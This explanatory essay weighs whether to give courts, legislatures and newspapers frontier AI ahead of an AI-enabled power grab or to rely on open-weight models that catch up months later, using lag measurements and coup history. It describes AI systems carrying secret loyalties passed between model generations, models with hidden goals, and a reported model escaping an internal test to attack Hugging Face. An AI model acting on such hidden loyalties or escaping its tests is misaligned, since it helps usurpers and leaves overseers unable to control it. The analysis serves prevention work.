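# Giving defenders capable AI before a power grab, or relying on open models that arrive later

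## The threat and the two ways to prepare for it

A power grab is an illegitimate seizure of control over a state by one person or a small group. It can happen in a day, as when officers take the capital and announce a new government, or in stages, as when an elected leader fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists until nobody remains who will refuse an order. Some researchers now argue that advanced AI will make both kinds easier, because it can do work for which a usurper has always needed other people. Courts, legislatures, auditors, newspapers and rival organisations could resist better with capable AI of their own, but people disagree about when they need it. One view is that somebody must give it to them before a power grab. The other is that open models, which anyone can download and which trail the best models by some months, will reach them soon enough.

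### Who could attempt a power grab

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the threat in detail in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy. They think the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of companies that build frontier models, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time, released or not. They argue that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, civil servants to carry out policy and a workforce to keep the economy running, and any of these people can refuse. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but very few in mature democracies, where soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to do the same. An AI workforce that obeyed one person would remove the need for this human cooperation.

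The candidates start from different positions. A head of state already has lawful authority, can claim that military systems ought to obey the commander-in-chief, and can do most of what is needed openly. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson gave Venezuela as the best example of this route without AI. Venezuela was a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century, and by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. It is hard to name the day it changed, which makes "before a power grab begins" a difficult deadline to plan around. The head of an AI company has the models from the start but no claim to command an army, and would have to hide the scheme from staff, auditors and military buyers, possibly for years. Davidson thinks that technical hurdle is much higher. Senior officers already command force, but today they still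 need other soldiers to join them or stand aside.

### Three risk factors

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote in April 2025 that the danger came from three risk factors, all of which depended on AI much more capable than the models of that time.

One threat is that AI systems could be openly loyal to a single leader. A government that replaces soldiers or officials with AI systems has to decide whose orders they follow. A head of state may win that argument without deceiving anyone during a crisis, when few people want to delay deployment.

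Another is secret loyalty, where AI systems appear to serve an institution while working for somebody else. A chief executive could order a company's internal models to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation. Each generation would pass it on until a later model with the same loyalty was running inside the armed forces. Researchers have built demonstration models with concealed goals of this sort, though in 2025 such deception was still crude and easy to discover.

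The remaining factor is exclusive access, meaning that only a few people can use the most powerful AI capabilities, such as strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence. Forethought expects fewer developers to have these capabilities, and fewer people within each developer to have access to them. Rising costs squeeze out competitors; by one estimate, the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. The first company to automate its own research might also pull ahead of the rest, or a government might merge the leading projects into one. Inside a company, managers may restrict employees' access to dangerous capabilities while executives or senior officials demand exemptions, and AI may replace researchers who would otherwise have had access to the models. Outsiders might not know how capable the models had become.

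Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked why, if powerful AI lets someone do a bad thing, other people can't use powerful AI to stop them. The answer depends on the risk factor. With exclusive access, the others have worse AI, so giving them better AI addresses the problem directly. Weaker AI is also part of the problem with secret loyalty, since auditors may miss a hidden loyalty because their AI is weaker than the AI that planted it. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a scenario in which a company's systems tilt government decisions for years and leave traces too subtle for less advanced models to detect.

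Open loyalty is much harder to fix by handing out models. If a president's robots obey the president, nobody else can install different software on them, and an outside AI can offer analysis but has no legal power to act. Hadshar pointed out in a later 80,000 Hours interview that this kind of power grab needs no gap in capability. It could happen even if several equally good companies were selling to the government. The remedy is rules about whom the systems obey.

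This is why exclusive access is central to the dispute. Forethought argues that if everyone had the relevant capabilities, a small group would still struggle to take over a country, because others could keep it in check. But exclusive access may not be enough on its own for a power grab. Davidson told AXRP that this was "a lot less clear" for a head of state than the route through a loyal army, and that the most obvious use of a superior model would be to get advice on how to put loyal systems into the army and other critical places. If he is right, AI would be most useful to a court or a newspaper while people can still contest those deployments, and much less useful afterwards.

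### What checking institutions do

A checking institution is a body that can expose, block or resist a power grab. Legislative committees can summon officials and demand documents, auditors can trace spending, newspapers can publish what insiders tell them, courts can order the government to stop, and rival organisations can refuse to cooperate. Much of this depends on people inside the executive being willing to disclose what they know or refuse orders, and on the government moving slowly enough for judges to rule in time.

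O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, expect AI to weaken these supports. A civil servant who receives an unlawful order may fear prosecution under the next president, or just find the order repugnant. An AI agent optimised for obedience has neither reason to refuse. It also won't leak by default, whereas the public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because employees or officers spoke up. Fast, coordinated action might be over before a court could forbid it, leaving injured citizens to sue afterwards. And if an AI system acts online without identifying itself, nobody may be able to trace the harm to an official. The three scholars suggest that keeping the constitutional balance may require speeding up AI for the other branches, especially the judiciary, but they pose this as a question for research.

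The gap in capacity could be large. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) cites Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analysing video that 20 people use to do work that once took 2,000. He argues that congressional staff lack the expertise to evaluate such systems, and that official secrecy often stops them from looking. Forethought had in mind AI that surpasses top human experts, but Rozenshtein thinks existing tools are enough to cause much of the shift in power toward the president. He also doubts that expertise alone would fix the problem, since legislators and judges might understand the technology and still defer. Giving a committee excellent AI would therefore not be enough if its majority were compliant.

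In a hypothetical country, only the executive can use a model stronger than anything the public can buy or download. After a cyberattack on the power grid, the president declares an emergency. Within days the executive issues several thousand orders that freeze accounts, dismiss officials and reassign police, each with a competent legal justification drafted by the model. An oversight committee with a dozen staff asks for the records and receives two million pages. A court receives a request to suspend the orders, but most will take effect before the judge finishes reading the government's brief. A newspaper has a file suggesting that somebody prepared the orders before the attack, but its reporters cannot tell whether the file is genuine. Whatever they print will compete with a large volume of government messages tailored to each reader.

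All three institutions still have their legal powers, but they don't have enough skilled staff to read, check and draft. A model as strong as the executive's would do much of that work. A weaker model might be enough, at least for getting through the two million pages, but it would probably help less in finding something that a stronger model had helped to hide.

### Weights, servers and unreleased models

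An AI model's weights are the numbers, or parameters, that training produces. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses that a developer cannot recall such a model after release, and that users can get around its built-in safeguards, for instance by training it further. Supporters of open-weight models accept much of this. Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which has more than two hundred signatories including OpenAI, Google and Meta, concedes that modified versions are difficult to trace but argues that defenders need models comparable to those that cyberattackers use.

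The alternative is access through a company's servers. The company keeps the weights and can monitor requests, refuse them or cut a customer off. A government can also pressure the company. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary directed Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, Anthropic suspended them for every customer to avoid compliance problems. The court in the invented country could lose its AI in the same way, on the order of the executive whose conduct it was judging.

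Server access can also fail without government involvement. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The ‘dangerous’ AI models are the ones saving us* recounts how an OpenAI model escaped an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, the main host of open-weight models. The platform's defenders turned to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models for help but repeatedly ran into their safety protections. A model on the defenders' own machines avoids both problems, but running models this way also leaves nobody able to stop a malicious user.

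Neither route necessarily gives an institution the best existing model. Developers use models internally for months before releasing them, and may withhold some entirely. Anthropic, for example, withheld its Mythos model from public use over safety concerns, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The US executive now has a special role before release. Scientific American reported that a June 2026 White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, allows companies to voluntarily share new models with the government for up to 30 days before wider release. By August, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, the administration was also choosing which outside organisations got early access to certain Anthropic and OpenAI models, although the White House called participation voluntary.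 The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, regards the arrangement as de facto licensing that Congress has not explicitly authorised.

A 30-day government preview means an executive can have a stronger model than its courts and legislature for a while, even if no one has planned to seize power. Governments have ordinary reasons to look first at models that find security flaws very quickly, and a 30-day preview is much less serious than a power grab.

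### The two strategies

Prepositioning means giving capable AI to institutions that check power, such as oversight committees, courts and newspapers, before a power grab begins. A developer can do this by releasing the weights of a model at or near the frontier, which also makes the model available to everyone else, including criminals. Or it can keep the weights closed and commit to serving named institutions. This approach, called guaranteed access, limits misuse, but an executive might be able to interfere with the supply. The strongest short argument for prepositioning is that a usurper gains by denying opponents similar AI, and can do so more easily once the attempt is under way. Some advocates of open models start from a more general worry about who controls AI. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that the dangers of advanced AI are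 real but objects to letting a handful of companies decide who can work at the frontier.

Later diffusion means relying on open-weight models that reach today's frontier level some months afterwards. The strongest short argument for it is that institutions eventually get the same capability, while society gets time to prepare before everyone else has it. Davidson makes a version of this point even though he considers AI-enabled coups a more important problem than AI-assisted biological terrorism. He told AXRP that preventing the release of open models might never become necessary, depending on how far ahead closed models are and how quickly defences can go up. The obvious objection is that the people with the best model keep their advantage in the meantime. The blogger pgasawa, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, grants that weaker open models would avoid the safety problem but thinks they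 would not resolve the concentration of power.

Much of the choice depends on four lengths of time. The internal lead is the time between a developer's first use of a model inside the company and the model's public release. The catch-up lag runs from that release to the release of an open-weight model of equal capability. Preparation time is how long the committee, the court and the newspaper then need to put an available model to use, including finding machines to run it and training staff. Consolidation time runs from the start of a power grab until no one can realistically reverse it.

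Suppose the executive moves on the first day the developer uses the stronger model, and the institutions need a model just as good. Later diffusion then works only if the internal lead, the catch-up lag and the preparation time add up to less than the consolidation time. Practice on older models could shorten the preparation, and a weaker model might be enough for some of the work. But the institutions would only have caught up with the model the executive had at the start, and by then the executive might be using a better one.

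## How long open models take to catch up

Researchers measure the catch-up lag by taking an open-weight model's score on a test, finding the first closed model that scored as high, and counting the days between the two releases. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published on 4 November 2026. On an index that combines many tests, it was on par with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier.

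By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The lag grows until the next strong open release and then drops, so release-day figures show open models at their best. Raschka's release-day figures include 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and 175 for Amazon Ergo in December 2026. Ergo was the best American open-weight model, but it was about three months further behind than the best Chinese one. An oversight committee that refuses to run Chinese models would have to plan for the longer wait.

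These measurements all give the age of the closed models that open ones now match. Nobody can yet measure how long open developers will need to match Claude Fable 5.2, which led Raschka's comparison with 368 points to Kimi's 337. Anyone relying on open models to catch up has to assume that the next wait will be similar to the previous ones.

### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it compared the best open and closed models since January 2023 and found that open models took an average of 3.5 months to reach the same score, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch rounds this to around three months in its headline. The average gap in score was 7 points. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if it scored slightly lower but the difference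 might be noise, as with DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125 to GPT-4's 126.

In May 2026, Epoch AI used a somewhat different method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or 8 points, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This method also favors open models, because an open model counted as level if it beat the closed one in only 5% of repeated resamples of the benchmark results. If Epoch had required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag would have been six months.

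The rise in Epoch's estimate from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is widening. Epoch changed its method between the two estimates, and the uncertainty interval around the earlier one already extended past five months.

Estimates differ more depending on whether developers can see the test. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, open models trailed by roughly 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Epoch accepts that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and thinks a plausible reason is that their developers optimise harder for the public ones. Hosting problems might explain part of the difference, because people running private tests often use outside firms to host open models, and a badly configured host can lower a model's scores. But developers haven't seen a court's case files either, so an institution is probably safer planning with the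 8-to-10-month figure.

The measured gap also depends on how a researcher combines the tests. When Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, Epoch's index rated it level with the best closed model of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Raschka's index put it 71 days behind. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* groups tests by era and sets the best result in each era to 100. By that measure, open models only caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from late 2022, when Llama 3.1 was released.

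Lags also vary by skill, and governments have tested hacking most closely. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a cyber lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports the results behind the estimate. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert around 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI gives the simulated attack less weight because it has fewer long exercises than short tasks.

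In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported Epoch's own estimate of the lag. By then, the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 160, between GPT-5.4 from March and GPT-5.5 from April, while the closed frontier was at 171. They warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests. But results on CyberGym, a public benchmark for finding known security flaws, would suggest no lag if taken alone. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on it and beat two of the leading American models, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

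Moonshot's models show the same unevenness. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index when its weights came out. But in the simulated network attack it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while NIST, the US standards agency, reports 28.5 for the best American models. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind on the general index and about five months behind in hacking, based on AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which matches it with a closed model from June.

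The cyber figures are relevant to a newspaper defending its own network, but for an auditor with two million pages to read, performance on office work is a better guide, and there is less evidence about it. Mantell and Stewart describe an experiment in which Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as drafting short research reports and building data tools. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks like coding and data analysis, and the open-weight models struggled even with those. The test was small, with one attempt per task, but its tasks are closer than hacking exercises to the work of committee staff.

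Defenders with limited hardware may wait longer. The strongest open-weight models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, are much too big for a consumer graphics card. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 study which found that models small enough for such a card match the frontier within a year. A local newspaper with one good desktop computer might be up to a year behind, even if a national court with its own servers is only a few months behind.

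### Models that have not come out yet

All these figures measure the lag from a closed model's public release, so they leave out the lead that a power-seeker inside the company or the government would have from access to unreleased models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Epoch gives unreleased models as one reason its four-month estimate may be too low.

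Companies rarely publish when their staff began using a model, so the internal lead is much harder to measure than the catch-up lag, but some dates set a minimum. According to Epoch's data, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it 117 days later, on 16 April 2025. OpenAI must have had some version of the model before announcing it.

On the May 2026 version of Epoch's index, o3 scored 147.3. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 came close in July 2025 with 145.8, and Kimi K2.5 passed o3 in January 2026 with 148.2. Open models therefore caught up about three months after o3's release if Qwen3's score is close enough to count, or about nine months after if it isn't. Someone who had o3 in December 2024, before its release, had about four months more, for a head start of seven or thirteen months.

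Some models have a shorter gap before release. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public on 13 October, although its own staff presumably had it for some time before then. Other systems stay internal for longer. Google DeepMind announced its AI Co-Mathematician in May 2026, and Epoch still listed it as unreleased later that month. When a developer withholds a model altogether, as Anthropic did with Mythos, the internal lead has no fixed end.

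Governments can also lengthen the lead. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported on 23 June that the Trump administration was still debating how to release Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Raschka measures the catch-up lag for Fable 5 from 9 June, a few days before Anthropic suspended the model for every customer, so the lag can include days when the public had no access to the closed model.

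If a company has a model internally for about four months before releasing it, the minimum for o3, and open models take another four to ten months to catch up, the total lag would be eight to fourteen months. The evidence for the internal lead is much weaker than the evidence for the catch-up time. A company planning a power grab would also have a reason to delay release, so its internal lead may be longer than usual.

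### What could lengthen or shorten the wait

Later diffusion depends on a few companies continuing to release the weights of their best models. In November 2026 Alibaba launched its flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. Alibaba had withheld weights before. Epoch's records list Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max as closed in 2025, while Alibaba published the weights of other Qwen models. Losing Moonshot's releases would matter more. If no Chinese developer had published weights, Amazon Ergo would probably have been the best open model, and Raschka's lag on 3 December would have been 177 days instead of 93.

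Developers of open models may also become more cautious as their models improve. Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments, according to Axios. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October but didn't release its weights until November. These delays were short, but a developer that feared misuse could wait longer.

The United States might also obstruct methods that followers use, such as distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation would explain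 the model's uneven results if Moonshot trained it mostly on outputs about general knowledge, programming and similar work and much less on hacking. This is a plausible guess from a pattern of scores. If it is right, a successful crackdown on distillation would lengthen the wait most for general skills, where open models are now closest. Distillation can do little to shorten the internal lead, because a follower without inside access has to wait until it can query the stronger model.

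The leaders have more computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. So far, followers have stayed close with much less. By Epoch's rough estimates, OpenAI used eleven times as much computation to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, yet the Chinese model came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later. Reaching a given level takes less computation once someone else has shown that it is possible.

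Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-run gap between open and closed models as more about economics than ability. Closed developers might pull ahead by training their models directly on user feedback, which requires many active customers. Open models could win business in cheap, repetitive work, and this would attract investment, though much of it would probably go into efficient models for particular fields.

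Some evidence points the other way. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag by about 4.4 months. It uses data from the evaluation group METR on the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long people need for them. It also finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would catch up in about eleven months, which seems unlikely because Epoch and AISI have found no convergence nearly that fast. Mozilla also campaigns for open AI. Still, according to its report, the US government debated a ban on open weights and decided against it, so a ban is less likely than before to lengthen the lag suddenly.

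### If AI progress speeds up

A court's disadvantage against a better-equipped executive depends on how much better the executive's model is, which the lag in months measures only roughly. If progress were ten times faster and the lag were still four months, open models would be behind by 40 months of progress at today's pace. Forty months before December 2026, the leading model was GPT-4, which scores about 126 on Epoch's index, compared with 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. An internal lead of another four months would double the 40-month deficit.

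The main reason to expect such a change is that AI might take over building better AI, with each generation speeding up the next. People in the industry call this recursive self-improvement and disagree about how far it has gone. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* adds that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and that the company credited Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment.

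The following month, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). That sounds quite different from the October report, but both could be true. AI may contribute a lot of labour while the overall rate of progress stays steady, for instance because each further improvement takes more work than the last. The October report deserves more weight on pace, since it drew on internal measurements, and a chief executive has reasons to make his company's methods sound powerful.

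Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that progress had become noticeably faster since the summer, and that an important reason was that AI was doing more of the work on its successors, according to *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). He was arguing for a slowdown, and critics suspected the large labs of wanting rules that would burden smaller rivals. Epoch's index slightly supports his claim. Bogaart and colleagues note that Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend for reasoning models, but a few high scores can't show whether AI research labour or extra computing power was responsible. In Epoch's office-work experiment, even the best models fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results, both of which a lab would need to automate research fully.

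All this fits a modest acceleration better than a tenfold one, but even a modest one matters. If progress were 50% faster, a four-month lag would equal six months of progress at today's rate.

People who favor relying on later open models can reply that the developers of those models would speed up too. Whether this answers the objection depends on how much and how soon they do. Suppose that open models start four months behind and the leader suddenly starts progressing ten times faster. The gaps below are in months of progress at today's pace.

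| What open developers do | Gap after 4 months | Gap after 12 months | Calendar lag after 12 months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keep today's pace | 40 | 112 | about 11 months |
| Go five times faster at once | 24 | 64 | about 6 months |
| Go ten times faster, but four months later | 40 | 40 | 4 months |
| Go ten times faster at once | 4 | 4 | about 12 days |

The reply holds completely in the last row, where the capability gap never grows and the wait for any particular model shrinks from four months to twelve days. A court would be better off than today if it could put each new model to use quickly enough.

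In the third row, the followers eventually match the leader's speed and the calendar lag never changes, but the gap is ten times as large as before. For the first four months, these followers are in the same position as those who never speed up. If a power grab becomes irreversible in less time than that, their later acceleration comes too late.

To speed up immediately, open developers would need research AI about as good as the leader's and enough computing power to run its experiments. They might get the AI if the acceleration came from models that anyone could rent. If it came from a model that the leader kept to itself, they would have to work with an older one, while the leader could use the unreleased model to build the next throughout its internal lead. Open developers' smaller share of the chips would also hold them back more than it does now, because running a large automated research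 programme takes much more computation than copying a known result.

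## How fast power grabs are decided, and what counterweights do

Whether a wait of several months matters depends on how long the power grab takes. A power-seeker may also use a new model quietly for some time before doing anything that others would recognise as a power grab, and open models keep advancing in the meantime. So later diffusion can deliver an equal model in time only if:

*internal lead + catch-up lag + preparation time < time in secret use + consolidation time*

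The internal lead and the catch-up lag add up to roughly 8 to 14 months. Preparation time is mostly guesswork. Three months would be quick for a court that has to buy machines and train clerks, and adding it brings the total to 11 to 17 months. For a president who first sees a model in a 30-day government preview, only one month of the internal lead counts, and that total falls to 8 to 14 months.

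### A sudden coup

Coups are usually over long before open models would arrive. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, who maintain a list of coup attempts since 1950, count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

Some attempted power grabs collapse within hours. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) describes how, on the afternoon of 20 July 1944, many German officers at first believed assurances that the whole army had joined the plot against Hitler. Once Joseph Goebbels announced on the radio that Hitler was alive, even supporters of the plot began to desert it. In Tokyo in February 1936, junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers occupied large parts of the city centre. The army took three days to defeat them only because its generals wanted to avoid a battle in the capital.

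South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, attempted something closer to the power grab people fear from an elected executive. He declared martial law at 10:23 p.m. on 3 December 2024, and the National Assembly voted to revoke it 157 minutes later, according to Inquirer's *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul* (2024). His decree had banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and soldiers tried to enter the building. The opposition-controlled Assembly still voted unanimously against him while citizens protested in the streets, as DW's *South Korea ends martial law after parliamentary rejection* (2024) reported. The constitution requires the president to end martial law if a majority of the Assembly asks, according to Reuters' *South Korea’s short-lived martial law*. Yoon lifted it at about 4:30 a.m.

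The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience* credits the failure of martial law to responsive institutions, mobilisation over social media and civic courage. Before Yoon went on television, lawmakers already had a constitutional rule that let them end martial law and the means to reach each other. If Yoon had been relying on a new AI model that night, the Assembly would have had to wait until at least the following November for an equally capable open model.

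In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh offers an explanation of why the first hours of a coup matter so much. He assembled data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants, and concluded that a coup is a coordination game rather than a battle or a kind of election. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes a definition of such a game as a situation in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". An officer who hears that a coup has begun tries to guess which side the other officers will join, and joins it too, whatever he thinks of the plotters. Plotters therefore seize the main broadcaster and announce that they have already won. If enough officers believe them, they do win. The stronger side can still lose. In Moscow in 1991, the junta had much more force than Boris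 Yeltsin's supporters but was so unsure of its troops that it called off the attack on parliament.

Orbach accepts most of this but thinks Singh gives too little weight to ideology and civilians. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. In Japan, the rebels of 1936 lost their chance when the emperor ordered the army to put them down, because even their sympathisers considered him divine. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters captured a television station and broadcast their victory, but they still lost, partly because angry crowds surrounded their tanks. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* argues that loyalty mattered more than messaging in one of Singh's own cases, in which loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters. If these critics are right, a usurper has to convince or overcome more people than Singh thought, but the contest is still short.

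Capable AI could matter in those hours, for example by helping a broadcaster check whether a video of a general surrendering is real. The broadcaster would need to have the AI already, and officers would need to trust the broadcaster. Singh told On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook* that Twitter is good at spreading information but spreads it privately, whereas a coup depends on common knowledge, which means everyone knows what everyone else has heard. In Spain in 1981, King Juan Carlos defeated a coup by opposing it on television in his military uniform. Giving every journalist a private AI assistant would not create common knowledge as his broadcast did.

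A sudden coup is decided in about a week, while open models take 11 to 17 months to catch up. They could help only if the plotters had already been using their model in secret for most of a year. That is plausible. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that power grabs might often come at the end of a long, messy process, and armies tend to buy new technology slowly, although she worries that they will move slowly for years and then suddenly very fast. A chief executive who had planted a hidden loyalty in military systems might have to wait years for the army to deploy them. Open models would surpass the model used to plant the loyalty well before then, and auditors could use them to look for it if they had reason to suspect it.

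### An elected leader who takes years

Gradual power grabs leave much more time. Hugo Chávez became president of Venezuela in 1999. According to Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt's *How Democracies Die* (2018), observers did not widely recognise the country as an autocracy until 2017, when a new constituent assembly usurped the legislature's powers. On that timescale, a 17-month delay would leave more than 90% of the period remaining. AI would have to make the process about 13 times faster for the delay to outlast it. Venezuela is only one example, and an unusual one, because democracies rarely backslide all the way to dictatorship, according to 80,000 Hours.

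AI can help a court defend itself only if it arrives before the leader captures that court. Suppose a president fills the constitutional court with loyalists in month six, has an ally buy the main broadcaster in month 14 and rewrites the electoral law in month 30. If an equally capable open model takes 12 months to reach working order, it comes six months too late for the court. The broadcaster can use it for two months before the sale, and the opposition parties can use it for 18 months before the electoral law changes. The open model then arrives early enough for the country as a whole, but the president already controls the court, which was the body best placed to strike down the electoral law.

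Some gradual power grabs don't depend on having a better model. A head of state can make military AI personally loyal without any capability lead, and Hadshar attributes that outcome to backsliding inside the government and the failure of AI companies to act together to prevent it. By contrast, a company that secretly built a robot army would need a large lead, which she thinks would take a very big intelligence explosion, meaning extremely fast recursive self-improvement. The timing condition is the wrong test for the head of state's power grab, because the courts and the opposition could have equal models from the first day and still lose.

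### A company that pulls far ahead

No historical case shows how long this takes. Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours includes an invented scenario in which a company automates AI research in 2029 and wins three of the nine seats on a government council that controls all American AI development. By 2035, its executives are powerful enough to seize control of the council outright. She wrote the scenario as an illustration, so the six years are only a working assumption.

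The result depends mostly on how fast open developers progress. Suppose the company starts progressing at ten times today's pace and has the model it needs after a year. If open developers stay at today's pace, they would need about 112 months from that model's release to match it. With a four-month internal lead and three months of preparation added, the institutions would wait almost ten years, which is much too long. If open developers speed up as much as the company and stay four months behind, the wait is 11 months, and the institutions have about five years to spare.

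Only a large error in the six-year figure would change either answer, but such an error is quite possible. A company that far ahead might consolidate its power in less than 11 months, in which case later diffusion fails in both versions. The company might also never release the model. In Hadshar's scenario, by 2032 only people with direct connections to the council or the major AI companies can use the most advanced tools, and most citizens get limited consumer versions.

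### When refusal stops working

Even if defenders get an equally capable model in time, it may do little good. AI can help a newspaper prove that an order was illegal, but people then have to refuse the order, go on strike or block the street. Forethought warns that a usurper could make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective by replacing the people who take part with AI workers.

Hadshar describes labour as something valuable that a government can't confiscate, because if it locks workers up, it loses their work. This is partly why it is hard for a government to cancel an election today, since doing so would badly harm both the country and the government. If machines did nearly all the work, and an automated army could defeat any uprising, people might be furious about a cancelled election but have no way to punish the government. A ruler could therefore finish consolidating power while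 judges were still hearing cases and newspapers were still publishing. Those institutions might then receive an excellent model and use it to document abuses that nobody could stop.

A usurper may not need to automate the whole army to seize power. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Hadshar suggests that a small number of AI-driven drones and enough control over information could convince everyone else that the outcome was settled. Singh's theory helps explain why. Soldiers hesitate because they don't know what other soldiers will do, and that hesitation helped defeat the junta in Moscow. Machines built to obey one person would not hesitate this way, and the human units would know that.

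Late help may be worth more than this suggests for a time. Hadshar agrees that manual work could prove hard to automate, so human labour might become more valuable before it becomes less valuable. Electricians and dockworkers could still hurt a ruler whose ministries ran on AI, and an open model could help them organise even if it arrived late. Civil servants, on whom courts and auditors depend, would probably lose their leverage sooner because office work is easier to automate.

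### Counterweights in place beforehand

Giving defenders AI in advance has never been tested in a power grab. But rulers have long guarded against coups by dividing the state's armed power among competing organisations, such as a presidential guard, a militarised police force or a militia, which report to the government separately from the army. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. Erica De Bruin, who has studied the practice in the most detail, defines it this way in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*.

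De Bruin used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources to record the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years, including who supervised each force and where it was deployed. De Bruin (2021) says in *6+1 Questions* that many earlier studies had looked mainly at rulers who counterbalanced and stayed in power, which made it hard to tell whether counterbalancing was the reason. She also included rulers who counterbalanced and lost power. Jerg Gutmann of the University of Hamburg calls her book the most comprehensive account so far of whether counterbalancing works.

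*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance, meaning they keep several separate armed forces. This might make it harder for plotters to coordinate, or it might give some soldiers a motive to fight back. Sixteen case studies mostly supported the second explanation. A presidential guard has reason to fear that new rulers will disband it, so it resists them. Of the 16 attempts, 12 failed and four succeeded, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*. The review adds that military strength was only weakly related to either counterbalancing or coup success, so it is an unlikely explanation for the result.

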